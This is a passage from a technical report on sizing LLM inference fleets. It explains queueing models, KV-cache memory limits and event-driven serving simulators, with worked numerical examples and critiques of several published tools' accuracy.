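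*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect in a production service. The service deleted caches after five minutes, but most pauses in its coding sessions lasted between one and ten minutes. Over one day, 59% of 35,037 sessions lost their cache at least once, and reprocessing the lost text accounted for 31.5% of the estimated cost. Keeping caches longer would have reduced computation but used more memory.

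### Which way the averages mislead

A fleet sized for average demand is too small at the daily peak. At Ant Group, requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of the daytime level. If nights last twelve hours and weekends are as quiet as weeknights, the daytime rate is about 2.1 times the weekly average. Copilot's traffic in the United States peaked at four to five times its quiet level, although traffic would vary less for a service with users on every continent. Bursts further increase the capacity needed. Multiplying 2.1 by the twofold error in the Alibaba experiment suggests that a fleet sized for the weekly average and smooth arrivals could be about a quarter of the size it needs to be.

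Quiet nights may also free fewer chips than the drop in requests suggests. Ant Group's requests fell by more than 80%, but measured GPU utilisation fell only from 74.8% to 61.4%. Zheng and colleagues don't explain the difference. One likely reason is that utilisation readings usually record whether a chip is busy, and a small batch can keep a chip busy. Agents that start work on a schedule, which accounted for 36% of tasks, also spread their tasks more evenly over the day.

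Request counts are also a poor guide to GPU use when models differ. GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.7 Code each received about 9% of Ant Group's requests, but GLM 5.1 typically occupied 13 times as many GPUs.

A higher ratio of input to output tokens would instead lower Epoch AI's estimate of demand from software engineers, which assumed 25 input tokens for each output token. Zhu and colleagues' logs contain 294 input tokens for each output token, counting cached input and reasoning, and Copilot's typical request has a similar ratio. At 294 to 1, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate would fall from about 160 million output tokens a second to 13 million. Zhu and colleagues' developers were a small group of researchers and their colleagues, so the exact ratio may not apply to other companies, but 25 to 1 looks much too low for coding agents. The number of chips needed would not fall in proportion to output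 tokens, because generating each one requires reading a very long KV cache.

A planner can overestimate or underestimate prefill demand, depending on which average they use. Zhu and colleagues' data cover 357,000 requests with 54.9 billion input tokens, of which 2.34 billion were not served from the cache. These totals give three candidate averages.

| Prefill per request | Tokens | Size of the error |
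|---|---|---|
| Average prompt, ignoring the cache | 154,000 | 23 times too high |
| Average tokens not in the cache | 6,550 | none |
| Median tokens not in the cache | 875 | 7.5 times too low |

Requests that arrived after a pause, when their cache had already been deleted, raised the average far above the median. Lost caches caused 3.8 times as much prefill as new text did. The figure of 6,550 applies only to a service that keeps caches as long as Anthropic and OpenAI did for these developers. An operator with less memory would delete caches sooner and need more computation to serve the same users.

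## Queueing formulas for sizing a fleet

Dividing the tokens users request by the tokens a replica can produce in the same time gives the smallest fleet that can keep up on average. But requests arrive unevenly, so some have to wait. Queueing theory, which telephone engineers began developing in the early 20th century, estimates the wait from a few averages and a measure of spread.

Its most general result is Little's law:

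requests in the system = λ × average time each request spends there

Here λ is the arrival rate. If 50 requests arrive each second and each takes 20 seconds, then 1,000 are in progress on average. The law holds for any pattern of arrivals and any order of service, provided the queue does not keep growing.

A server, in this theory, is anything that handles one request at a time. Let c be the number of servers and E[S] the average service time, so that one server completes μ = 1/E[S] requests a second. Utilisation is then

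ρ = λ × E[S] ÷ c

In a fleet of c servers with utilization ρ, an average of cρ are busy. When ρ reaches 1, requests arrive as fast as the servers can finish them, and the queue no longer has a stable average wait.

### From one server to many

The simplest model, M/M/1, has one server, Poisson arrivals and exponentially distributed service times. Each M stands for "memoryless" and the 1 is the number of servers. The average wait at utilisation ρ is ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) mean service times, which is 1 at 50% utilisation, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%.

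With several servers and one shared queue, a request waits only if all of them are busy. The Erlang C formula gives the probability of that. Writing a for cρ,

C = [a^c ÷ (c!(1 − ρ))] ÷ [sum of a^k ÷ k! for k from 0 to c − 1, plus a^c ÷ (c!(1 − ρ))]

average wait = C × E[S] ÷ (c(1 − ρ))

The P99 wait is ln(100 × C) × E[S] ÷ (c(1 − ρ)) if C is above 1%, and zero otherwise.

| Servers sharing a queue, all at 80% utilisation | Chance of waiting | Average wait (service times) | P99 wait (service times) |
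|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 4.0 | 21.9 |
| 10 | 41% | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2% | 0.001 | 0.03 |

At the same load per server, the average wait is 20 times longer with ten separate single-server services than with one service that has ten servers. This is because one of the ten servers is often free when the others are busy. A large provider can therefore run its chips closer to full capacity than a small one can while meeting the same latency target.

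### When jobs differ in size

Service times for language models are often more spread out than the exponential distribution allows. For one server and any distribution of service times (M/G/1, where G stands for "general"), the average wait is

E[W] = λ × E[S²] ÷ (2(1 − ρ))

E[S²] is the average of the squared service time, so rare long jobs count heavily. Suppose a replica processes one prompt at a time, and 99 in 100 prompts need 0.1 seconds of prefill because most of their text is in the cache. The other one has lost its cache and needs 10 seconds. At 2.5 requests a second, utilisation is 50% and the average wait is 2.5 seconds. If every prompt needed 0.2 seconds, utilisation would still be 50%, but the average wait would be 0.1 seconds.

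No exact formula exists for the wait with several servers and general service times (M/G/c). Kimura's widely used 1994 approximation multiplies the Erlang C wait by (1 + C_s²) ÷ 2, where C_s is the CV of service times, their standard deviation divided by their average. C_s is 1 for exponential service times, which leaves the Erlang C wait unchanged. It is about 5 in the prefill example, which makes the wait almost 13 times as long.

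The approximation uses only the average and variance of job size, which don't determine the wait when there are several servers. For the same variance, a few enormous jobs may tie up one or two servers while short jobs pass through the others, whereas a larger number of moderately long jobs can block every server. *Novel Lower Bounds on M/G/k Scheduling* (2025) cites a paper on this problem, subtitled "why two moments of job size distribution are not enough".

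Published versions of the formula also need checking. *INFERENCE-FLEET-SIM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source planning tool built on Kimura's approximation. Its equation for the P99 wait multiplies the average wait by ln(100), which treats every request as if it had to wait. For ten servers at 80% utilisation with exponential service times, the equation gives a P99 wait of 0.9 service times, half the correct figure. The tool's documentation uses the correct equation.

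### What counts as a server

A replica with continuous batching works on many requests at once, so it is not obvious what c should count. It could count chips (or groups of chips that each hold one replica) or slots, where a slot is room in the batch for one request.

Suppose one GPU has 128 slots and each request holds its slot for 20 seconds. The GPU completes 6.4 requests a second when full. If 5.12 arrive each second, utilisation is 80% whether the GPU is modelled as one server or as 128. The single-server model, with a service time of 20 ÷ 128, or 0.16 seconds, gives an average wait of 0.6 seconds and a P99 wait of 3.4 seconds. The 128-server model, with a service time of 20 seconds, gives an average wait of 7 milliseconds, and fewer than 1% of requests wait at all.

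Slots are a better choice of server than GPUs, since a request can start as soon as any slot is free. vLLM Semantic Router's *Simulation Model Reference*, which documents Chen and colleagues' tool, warns that treating each GPU as one server inflates the P99, although their paper defines the servers as GPUs.

Patel, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Delay*, use a third model, in which up to k requests share one GPU's total speed and the rest queue. The average wait is then

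ρ^k ÷ (μ − λ)

where μ is the rate of the whole GPU. With k = 1 this is the single-server result. With k = 128, the wait in the example is practically zero at 80% utilisation and 0.6 seconds at 98%. On an H100 running Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, the measured TTFT followed the formula with k = 25, close to the measured average of 25.7 active requests. But k should be the maximum number of active requests, not the average, so the match is only modest support.

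Memory often sets the number of slots, meaning how many jobs can run at once, and a planner who counts a different resource can badly misjudge the wait. *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (2026) describes a case where the processors could handle eight jobs at once but memory could hold only four. With enough work to keep 3.2 slots busy on average, Erlang C predicts an average wait of 0.004 service times for eight slots and 0.75 for four.

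When each slot is counted as a server, the queueing formula has almost no effect on the size of a large fleet. In *FLEETOPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) planned fleets with between 112 and 32,592 slots per pool and found that the wait for a slot was negligible in all of them. The number of GPUs was therefore λ ÷ (0.85 × μ), rounded up, where λ is the arrival rate and μ is the service rate of one GPU. The 0.85 is a cap on utilisation, chosen to keep the queueing approximation within the range where it holds rather than to meet the latency target.

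### How many requests fit in memory

The formulas so far take μ as given. Nie, Si and Zhou (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference*, derive it for a replica whose limit is KV-cache memory. They measure memory in tokens and count how many tokens each request keeps in memory at each step, added up over all its steps. For a prompt of s tokens processed in chunks of ŝ, and a reply of o tokens, the total is

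g = s(1 + s ÷ ŝ) ÷ 2 + s × o + o(o + 1) ÷ 2

The first term is for prefill, when the cache grows chunk by chunk. The second is the cost of keeping the prompt in memory while the model writes the reply, and the third is for the growing reply itself. If the replica has room for M tokens and each step takes b seconds, then

μ = M ÷ (b × E[g])

If λ is greater than μ, the queue grows without limit under any scheduling policy. The queue stays bounded if λ is less than μ × (1 − δ), where δ is the size of the largest request divided by M, provided the scheduler admits waiting requests whenever there is room.

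In one test, an Nvidia A100 running Llama-3-8B had memory for 131,000 tokens and took 0.0372 seconds per step. Prompt and reply lengths were each uniformly distributed from 10 to 1,600 tokens. The average request used 1.08 million token-steps of memory, and the GPU could supply 3.52 million a second, so μ was 3.26 requests a second. The GPU actually completed 3.39 requests a second. Here δ is about 2.4%, so the two conditions nearly coincide.

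| Test | Predicted requests/s | Measured requests/s | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies of similar length | 3.26 | 3.39 | 4% |
| Prompts twice as long as replies | 3.96 | 3.65 | 8% |
| Replies twice as long as prompts | 2.90 | 2.97 | 2% |
| Longer prompts, then longer replies | 3.39 | 3.14 | 8% |
| LongBench v2, a set of long documents with questions | 0.56 | 0.61 | 8% |
| Eight GPUs, similar lengths | 25.8 | 26.7 | 3% |

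The smallest fleet that keeps up with demand is λ ÷ μ, rounded up. For 100 requests a second of the first kind, that is 31 GPUs, or 35 with a utilisation target of 90%. The formula can give too few GPUs. When prompts are twice as long as replies, it gives 26, but at the measured rate the service needs 28, so a fleet of 26 would fall steadily behind. A 90% utilisation target is enough to cover errors of this size.

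Nie and colleagues set the step time from 10,000 trial requests with the same mix of lengths, so the results do not show how well the formula would work for a chip nobody has tried. They also tested a small model on single GPUs, and a replica spread over several chips would need its own measured values of M and b. The formula does not give waiting times, and a stable fleet can still miss its latency target.

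### Sampling the queue instead of solving it

An average wait says little about the P99, which is what most latency targets specify. Microsoft's GAUSS, which Bharadwaj, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *GAUSS*, describe, estimates the whole distribution by generating random requests and following the queue they form. It uses a rule that Lindley published in 1952:

next request's wait = max(0, this request's wait + its service time − the gap before the next arrival)

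Suppose request A arrives at an idle server and needs 2 seconds. Request B arrives 1 second after A, so it waits 1 second. If B needs 3 seconds and request C arrives 1.5 seconds after B, C waits 1 + 3 − 1.5 = 2.5 seconds. If C needs half a second and nothing else arrives for 4 seconds after C, the queue is empty when the next request arrives.

GAUSS repeats this for thousands of requests, drawing each one's input, cached and output lengths from the expected mix and assuming Poisson arrivals. Adding each request's prefill time to a sampled wait gives a distribution of TTFT. Repeating this at higher arrival rates shows where P99 TTFT starts to climb steeply.

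GAUSS treats the prefill stage of one replica as a server that takes prompts one at a time in order of arrival. A prompt's service time depends on its number of uncached chunks, the text already in the cache and the decoding that shares each step. A request that gets a slot immediately may still wait behind someone else's 100,000-token prompt, and in a large fleet this delay is probably more common than waiting for a slot. GAUSS does not model requests that wait because memory is full, so it could underestimate delays for agents with very long histories.

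Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that replaying a recorded trace under-samples the slowest requests, because the trace is only one of many possible draws. This is a fair criticism of a single replay, but a simulator can also run many random traces. The real advantage of GAUSS is its speed, which makes it possible to try hundreds of traffic levels, request mixes and chips. The GAUSS report includes no comparison with real hardware, so the accuracy of GAUSS is unknown.

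### Sixteen times the traffic, 5.75 times the GPUs

Chen and colleagues' tool, inference-fleet-sim, uses Kimura's approximation to rank thousands of possible fleets in milliseconds, then runs a discrete-event simulation of the cheapest few to check that they meet a P99 TTFT target. Its GPU model has three main parameters: a fixed time per step, an extra time for each active request and the number of slots. The calculation needs no access to GPUs.

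For an enterprise chat workload on H100s with a 500-millisecond target, the tool gave these fleet sizes:

| Requests per second | GPUs | Requests per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 5 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 7 | 14.3 |
| 150 | 10 | 15.0 |
| 200 | 12 | 16.7 |
| 300 | 18 | 16.7 |
| 400 | 23 | 17.4 |

Traffic grows 16-fold while the fleet grows only 5.75-fold. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the pooling effect in Erlang C, but most of the difference comes from spare capacity in the smallest fleets. The tool estimates that the four GPUs serving 25 requests a second would have headroom up to 65, and that the 18 GPUs would have headroom up to 370. Between those two limits, traffic grows 5.7-fold and the fleet 4.5-fold. From 200 to 400 requests a second, the number of GPUs nearly doubles.

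The saving disappears at larger scale. In *FLEETOPT*, an undivided fleet for agent traffic grew from 240 GPUs at 100 requests a second to 4,794 at 2,000, almost exactly in proportion to traffic. A small company can expect to serve more requests per GPU as it grows, but a frontier developer should assume that twice the traffic needs twice the chips, unless the chips or software improve.

The paper also states that for chat the formula is conservative, predicting a P99 TTFT 8% to 14% above the simulated one. In its results for a fleet of 40 H100s, though, the formula predicted 7.9 milliseconds and the simulation gave 35. Both are far below the target, so the fleet size would not change, but the pattern explains a more serious failure.

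### The agent fleet that should have worked

Chen and colleagues then planned a fleet for coding agents. Twenty-four H100s would serve 20 requests a second at about 30% utilisation, with a P99 TTFT target of one second. The formula predicted that the fleet would meet the target, but the simulated P99 was 1.052 seconds. They conclude that long jobs block short ones. Some agent requests hold a slot for up to 300 seconds, and others queue behind them even though most of the fleet is idle.

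That explanation doesn't fit the tool's own rules. An H100 in its model has 256 slots for requests of up to 8,192 tokens, and the number of slots falls in proportion as that limit rises, so there are 32 slots at the 65,536 tokens allowed here. The fleet has 768 slots, and at 30% utilisation about 230 of them are busy. With Poisson arrivals and plenty of free slots, the number of busy slots has a standard deviation of only about √230, or 15, however uneven the service times are, so all 768 would almost never be busy at once. The simulator also sends each request to the least-loaded GPU, so a single GPU should rarely fill up either.

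Long prefill is a likelier cause of at least part of the delay. According to the same paper, prefill for a 65,000-token request takes 0.7 to 2.8 seconds on an A100 and about half as long on an H100, or 0.35 to 1.4 seconds. This delays the first token even when there is no queue. The formula doesn't capture this because it adds the average prefill time to the P99 wait, whereas the simulation adds each request's own prefill time. If more than 1% of prompts are close to the limit, P99 time to first token could exceed one second even on an empty fleet.

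The number of prompts that long depends on a synthetic workload. Chen and colleagues designed the agent trace to resemble coding-agent sessions, and they note that it does not come from a public production trace and that readers should treat its results accordingly. Its tail reaches 300,000 tokens. The similar trace in *FLEETOPT* has a P99 of 32,768 tokens for input and output combined, which would take perhaps half as long to prefill.

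The proposed remedy, a separate pool for short requests, is also hard to assess. In one table, the divided fleet of 25 GPUs has a P99 of 17 milliseconds for short requests and 147 for long ones, but in another its overall P99 is 495 milliseconds. The lower figures may come from a formula and the higher one from simulation. Sending requests to the 25 GPUs at random gave 292 milliseconds, which is hard to explain if mixing long and short requests was the problem. According to vLLM Semantic Router's *Capacity Planning Scenarios*, the 495 and 292 figures come from a simulation of 5,000 requests. At 20 a second, that is 250 seconds of traffic, less time than the longest job takes.

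Nobody checked this on real GPUs, and the original fleet missed its target by only 5%, so the case is weak evidence that long jobs block short ones at low utilisation. It is better evidence for subtracting the P99 prefill time, instead of the average, from the latency target before calculating how long requests may wait. *FLEETOPT* already does this.

### Which way each assumption errs

Assuming Poisson arrivals makes the predicted wait too short when traffic is bursty, as it often is. Kingman's approximation for one server accounts for burstiness by replacing (1 + C_s²) ÷ 2 with (C_a² + C_s²) ÷ 2, where C_a and C_s are the coefficients of variation of the gaps between arrivals and of the service times. With exponential service times, raising C_a from 1 to 2 makes the average wait 2.5 times as long. The approximation still treats each gap as independent of the last, so it underestimates the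 wait when bursts last for minutes.

Ramani and Tantawi of IBM defend the assumption in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*. An automatic controller can easily measure the average arrival rate and quickly solve the formula for every possible number of replicas. Operators know that the assumption makes the formula underestimate waits, so they can allow a margin for the error. The controller also re-estimates the rate every cycle, which accounts for slow changes such as the daily peak. This defense is reasonable for a service that can add replicas within minutes, but less so for a company ordering chips a year ahead. Agents that wait for one reply before sending the next request shift the error toward overestimating waits.

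Assuming **independent job sizes** also tends to make the formulas optimistic. If one customer sends many long requests at once, the queue is longer than the average mix suggests. A request's prompt and reply lengths can be related too. In Nie and colleagues' first test, the formula gives a capacity of 3.26 requests a second if the two lengths are independent. If every reply were exactly as long as its prompt, the averages would be the same but capacity would fall to 2.73, because the longest replies would also keep the largest prompts in memory.

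Formulas that assume a **steady state** can overstate or understate delay. They exaggerate the delay from a brief overload because they treat the load as permanent. In one of inference-fleet-sim's examples, an operator limits each of 40 H100s to six requests at a time to reduce power use by 40%. The formula gives an infinite wait because requests arrive faster than the GPUs can finish them, but the P99 TTFT in a 75-second simulation was only 190 milliseconds. vLLM Semantic Router recommends this setting for power cuts of 15 to 60 minutes, but the simulation doesn't support using it for that long. A backlog that grew steadily for 15 minutes would be 12 times as long as after 75 seconds, and the delay would be around two seconds, four times the target.

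Tests on real systems have the same problem. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) compares SGLang and vLLM at 1.68 requests a second. SGLang completed 1.66 a second and vLLM 1.58, so vLLM's queue grew throughout the test. Dividing the difference between the two completion rates by vLLM's rate gives about 5 seconds of extra wait for every 100 seconds of testing, or 30 seconds after ten minutes and three minutes after an hour. This estimate was 1.6 times too high on average, but the delay did grow with the length of the test. A TTFT measured near saturation is therefore hard to interpret without the test's duration.

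Using the daily average rate makes the steady-state formula too optimistic, because it leaves out the queue that builds up at the peak and has to clear afterwards.

**Fixed service times** cause the largest error if the planner measures them at the wrong load. In Ramani and Tantawi's model, each step takes a fixed time plus a little more for every request in the batch:

step time = α + X × δ

where X is the number of active requests. For Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, they fitted α = 6.68 milliseconds. With 1,024 input and 256 output tokens per request, their other fitted values give a δ of about 0.16 milliseconds. One request alone then takes 1.8 seconds, but in a full batch of 256 each takes 12.5 seconds. A planner who timed a single request and assumed that 256 slots would all run at that speed would expect 145 requests a second. The model gives about 20, so the planner would buy a seventh of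 the GPUs the service needs.

Timing requests in a full batch gives the right capacity but overstates how long requests take when load is light. Ramani and Tantawi avoid this error by letting the service rate change with the number of requests present. On 224 test runs with two small models, their predictions were off by an average of 5% to 8% for the time between tokens and 14% to 16% for the time to first token. They left out the runs closest to saturation, where queueing formulas are least reliable.

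The model also controlled a live group of H100 servers as traffic rose fourfold, and it missed a latency target in 7 of 127 control cycles. A simpler rule based only on decode throughput missed in 27 of 128 but used fewer replicas.

In other settings, queueing formulas have greatly overstated the wait. *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* found that, below saturation, a modified Erlang C formula predicted average waits 2.3 to 18 times longer than those observed on shared GPU clusters. The formula gave no prediction above saturation. The paper leaves the cause of the overestimate as an open problem. An operator who sized a fleet from those predictions would have bought more GPUs than the jobs needed.

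## Simulating a serving system event by event

A discrete-event simulator tracks every request and works out, in order, what each replica would do with it, whereas a queueing formula estimates waits from a few traffic averages. The simulator can replay a real trace, including its bursts, so it doesn't have to assume Poisson arrivals or a steady state. But it needs a copy of the serving software's rules and an estimate of how long each step on a replica takes.

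### The event loop

The program keeps a list of future events, sorted by time. It removes the earliest event, sets its clock to that event's time, updates the simulated service and adds any new events that follow. Nothing changes between events, so the clock jumps from one to the next.

In BLIS, the IBM simulator by Guhathakurta and colleagues, most events are arrivals or the ends of steps. When a request arrives, the program applies the admission and routing rules and puts it in a replica's queue. When a step ends, the program removes finished requests and forms the next batch. It admits waiting requests until the batch reaches its request or token limit, splits long prompts into chunks, and reserves KV-cache space for each request. If space runs out, it evicts a running request, whose cache must later be recomputed. A latency model then estimates how long the batch will take, and the program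 schedules the end of that step as a new event.

The simulator doesn't run a language model, so it takes the length of each reply from the trace or from a random draw. BLIS's median run took 5.7 seconds on ordinary processors, about 200 times faster than the real service. Runs with the same settings and random seed give identical output, so if a planner changes one setting and keeps the seed, any difference comes from that setting.

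### Three requests by hand

This example simulates a toy replica with invented numbers. Its KV cache holds 10 tokens, and each step takes 10 milliseconds plus 1 millisecond per token processed. Request A arrives at 0 ms with 4 input tokens and will produce 4 output tokens. B arrives at 13 ms with 3 input tokens and will also produce 4. C arrives at 20 ms with 2 input tokens and will produce 2. The replica takes requests in order of arrival and evicts the newest one when the cache runs out of space. A token takes up cache space once the model has processed it, so an output token doesn't need space until the step after the one that produced it.

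| Step | Start and end (ms) | What the batch does | Tokens processed | Cache in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–14 | Prefill A | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 14–28 | Decode A, prefill B | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 28–40 | Decode A and B | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 40–51 | Evict B, decode A | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 51–68 | Recompute B, prefill C | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 68–80 | Decode B and C | 2 | 9 |

At 28 ms, C is waiting, but A and B need the last two places in the cache for their next tokens. At 40 ms the cache is full and both need another place, so the replica evicts B and continues with A alone. B now has five tokens to process (its prompt and the two tokens it had already produced), but only three places are free. C's prompt would fit, but under these rules C can't overtake B in the queue. The replica admits B and C when A finishes at 51 ms.

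The time to first token is 14 ms for A, 15 ms for B and 48 ms for C. B's user also waits 28 ms between the second and third tokens, compared with 12 ms between the first and second. If the cache had room for 15 tokens, there would be no eviction, C would get its first token after 22 ms, and the last request would finish at 66 ms instead of 80 ms.

Small errors in predicted step times can change the schedule too. Suppose the latency model predicts 12 ms for the first step instead of 14. B, which arrives at 13 ms, now just misses the second batch and waits for the third. Its time to first token rises from 15 ms to 24, and the last request finishes at 87 ms, so underestimating one step by 2 ms has made the simulated service slower. Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2024), in *Vidur*, call these cascading errors and argue that a serving simulator needs more precise step times than a training simulator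 does, because the contents of a training batch don't depend on when the previous batch finished.

### Three ways to price a step

A batch can combine any number of requests of any length, so nobody can time every possible batch. Simulators use measured times for a limited set of cases and estimate the rest.

Agrawal and colleagues' simulator, Vidur, times each model operation on a real GPU. For most operations, the time depends only on the number of tokens in the batch. Attention time also depends on the length of each request's history, and communication time between chips depends on how much data moves. Vidur then uses small machine-learning models to estimate times for sizes it didn't measure. Prefill attention time grows with the square of prompt length, so Vidur treats prompts of 3,000 and 4,000 tokens as one prompt of 5,000 (3,000² + 4,000² = 5,000²).

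Such shortcuts can fail when a batch mixes long and short requests. Feng, Tan and colleagues (*Frontier*, 2026) found that Vidur's method predicted 0.151 ms for an attention operation that took 0.224 ms. Over 32 layers, that error adds up to 2.3 ms a step, or 0.6 seconds over a 250-token reply. Their simulator, also called Frontier, uses the shortest, longest and typical lengths in each batch, and its median error on attention was 3.5%.

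Frontier also measures how much memory is left for the KV cache. Most earlier simulators subtract only the model's weights from the chip's total memory, ignoring everything else the software stores. Feng and colleagues found that this overstated the space by 8% for one model and 27% for another, which raised simulated decode throughput by 24% and 32%, respectively. The larger cache in the toy example had a similar effect.

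*LLMServingSim 2.0* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also starts from timed operations. It profiles a single layer, which takes up to about two hours per combination of model and chip. It then builds a graph of which operations have to wait for which, and a network simulator runs the graph. This allows it to mix different kinds of chip, but in Guhathakurta and colleagues' tests it took a median of ten minutes to simulate 1,000 requests, longer than real GPUs needed to serve them.

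KernelSight-LM works at a finer level. A kernel is a small program that the GPU runs, such as one matrix multiplication, and a single operation may use several. Yao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KernelSight-LM*, price each kernel as

kernel time = max(efficiency factor × max(arithmetic time, memory time), launch time)

The arithmetic and memory times come from the chip's specifications. The efficiency factor, which is at least 1, is the ratio of the kernel's actual time to the longer of those two times. If a kernel needs 2 microseconds of arithmetic and 6 of memory transfer, and its factor is 1.5, its estimated time is 6 × 1.5 = 9 microseconds. The program adds up the kernel times in a step and then accounts for the CPU's work to schedule the step.

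Yao and colleagues learned the efficiency factors on three older chips and used them to predict kernel times on the GB200 without measuring any there. The average error per kernel was 12.1%. A short series of timings on the GB200 cut this to 3.8%, but the median error in time to first token fell only from 15.4% to 14.3%. More precise kernel times therefore do little to improve that prediction unless something else improves too. The method is still attractive for a company that must order chips before it can test them.

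BLIS doesn't time operations at all. Guhathakurta and colleagues wrote a formula for the whole step and fitted its coefficients once, to 15 runs of real servers with H100s:

step time = β₁ × prefill arithmetic + β₂ × KV-cache reads + β₃ × weight reads + β₄ × communication + β₅ × layers + β₆ × requests + β₇ + β₈ × mixture-of-experts layers

The first four terms are ideal times calculated from the chip and model specifications, and the rest are overheads. The original formula also had terms for decode arithmetic and prefill memory traffic, but the fit gave both a weight of zero. This agrees with the usual account that memory limits decode and arithmetic limits prefill. The fitted overhead per layer was tens of microseconds. At 50 microseconds per layer, this overhead would add 4 ms to every step of an 80-layer model, close to the 5 ms that Epoch AI fitted for Kimi K2.5.

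The formula adds prefill arithmetic time to memory time, so each prefill chunk lengthens the step it joins. Epoch AI's formula for a rack uses the larger of the two times. With 869 requests on that rack, adding the times would lower the estimated output by about 40%.

| Simulator | Measurements it needs | How it handles a chip that nobody has timed |
|---|---|---|
| Vidur, Frontier | Each operation on the target chip | It can't |
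| LLMServingSim 2.0 | Each operation on the target chip | It can import times from a simulator of the chip |
| KernelSight-LM | Kernels on older chips, and ideally on the target | Specifications and efficiency factors from older chips |
| BLIS | 15 runs of a whole server, once | Specifications and the same coefficients |

When Guhathakurta and colleagues replaced the fixed coefficients with published utilisation rates and dropped the overheads, the error in time to first token exceeded 100% on most models.

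### How close the predictions come

Guhathakurta and colleagues tested BLIS in 36 experiments, each with a different combination of model, chip, workload and settings. In each, they sent a real vLLM server about 10,000 requests at 4 to 20 a second, then replayed the same requests in the simulator. They had not used any of the six models to fit the coefficients.

| What BLIS predicted | Median error |
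|---|---|
| Average time to complete a request | 6.7% |
| P99 time to complete a request | 9.2% |
| Average time between tokens | 7.1% |
| Average time to first token | 17.6% |
| P99 time to first token | 29.0% |

The 6.7% error is close to the limit of what such a test can detect, because repeated runs of the same real server varied by up to about 5%. But it is a weak measure of how well BLIS predicts queues. Suppose a reply has 250 tokens, with the first arriving after 0.1 seconds and the rest 20 ms apart, for a total of 5.1 seconds. A 29% error in the time to first token would change that total by only 0.6%. The 29% matters more for a service that promises a fast first token. If BLIS underestimated P99 time to first token by 29%, a predicted 1.4 seconds would really be two seconds. Half of the experiments had larger errors.

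The median error in completion time also varied by chip, at 5.5% on the H100, 15.7% on the A100 and 13.3% on the cheaper L40S. Thirty of the 36 experiments ran on the H100, the chip used for the fit, and only two on the L40S, so the overall median mostly reflects accuracy on the H100. The median error rose to 25% for reasoning tasks, which had about 1,450 output tokens per request, though only two experiments covered them. A plausible explanation is that small errors in each step add up over more than a thousand steps, until requests enter and leave the simulated batch in the wrong order.

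Cho and colleagues report much smaller errors for LLMServingSim 2.0. Their headline average error is 0.95%. In a comparison with other simulators, it averaged 2.43% for conventional models and 1.81% for more complex set-ups. Most of their tests used 300 requests arriving at 10 a second, about half a minute of traffic, on the same types of GPU they had profiled. With 300 requests, the P99 depends on the slowest three. Errors can also cancel when averaged over a whole run. On the H100, simulated throughput was off by 3.29% from moment to moment, but the run's overall figures were off by only 1.54%.

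Guhathakurta and colleagues included LLMServingSim in their comparison and found median errors from 17% to 619% across the rival tools, so its median error was at least 17%. It was so slow that they could run it on only about a tenth of the requests in each experiment.

### One simulator, errors from 9% to 10,000%

Vidur's measured accuracy depends heavily on who tests it. Its developers reported request latency errors of less than 9%, and several other groups, including the three below, have since compared it with real servers.

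| Who tested Vidur | Measure | Error | Main cause, according to the testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Request latency | Under 9% | — |
| Feng and colleagues | Several, on a conventional model | 2.9% to 45.5% | Coarse predictions of operation times and memory |
| Yao and colleagues | Time to first token | 56% | No model of the ordinary processor's work |
| Yao and colleagues | Time between tokens | 436% | Timings taken in a different mode from real servers |
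| Guhathakurta and colleagues | Time to first token | Over 10,000% | An older scheduler without chunked prefill |

An error of 436% means that Vidur predicted gaps between tokens about 5.4 times as long as the real ones. Real servers usually run a recorded sequence of GPU commands, known as a CUDA graph, which saves the time of launching each kernel separately. Vidur's timings came from runs without CUDA graphs. Feng and colleagues found that CUDA graphs made decoding about three times as fast on one model, so this difference probably explains much of the error.

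The explanation for the 10,000% error is less convincing. Guhathakurta and colleagues write that Vidur processes each prompt in one piece, but their search for a deployment includes a Vidur scheduler with a chunk size. Feng and colleagues also list chunked prefill as a Vidur feature in their comparison of simulators. In the deployment search, Vidur's predictions of time to first token were 1.5 and 2.5 times the measured values, which is poor but far from a hundredfold error. Part of the larger error may therefore come from the settings the testers chose.

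A simulated queue that never clears could also produce an error of that size. Suppose 10 requests arrive each second, and the simulated server can handle only 8 per second while the real one can handle 12. After 1,000 seconds, the simulated wait will be more than four minutes, while the real wait will be a fraction of a second.

A tool's developers test it on the chips, software and workloads they built it for, while competitors often use it as supplied. Guhathakurta and colleagues used only the timings supplied with Vidur, and compared its predictions with the performance of a much newer version of vLLM. The choice of measure also matters. A server that isn't saturated finishes requests as fast as they arrive, so almost any simulator will predict its throughput correctly. KernelSight-LM's throughput error was below 1% under light load and 8% at saturation.

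Results for NVIDIA's AIConfigurator, which combines measured operation times without an event loop, are just as inconsistent. Yao and colleagues found a median error of 5% in its predictions of time between tokens on the GB200, compared with 6% for their own simulator. Feng and colleagues found errors of up to 200% in its estimates of how long a set of requests would take on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The 5% figure is probably the most reliable of these findings, since Yao and colleagues had no reason to favor a competing tool.

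Public measurements would make the comparisons fairer. *ServeTwin* (2026) describes a simulator that its developers checked against SemiAnalysis's public InferenceX results. Those results describe steady loads, so the developers also ran multi-turn conversations on their own H100 server to test how the simulator handles sudden changes.

### Where the error concentrates

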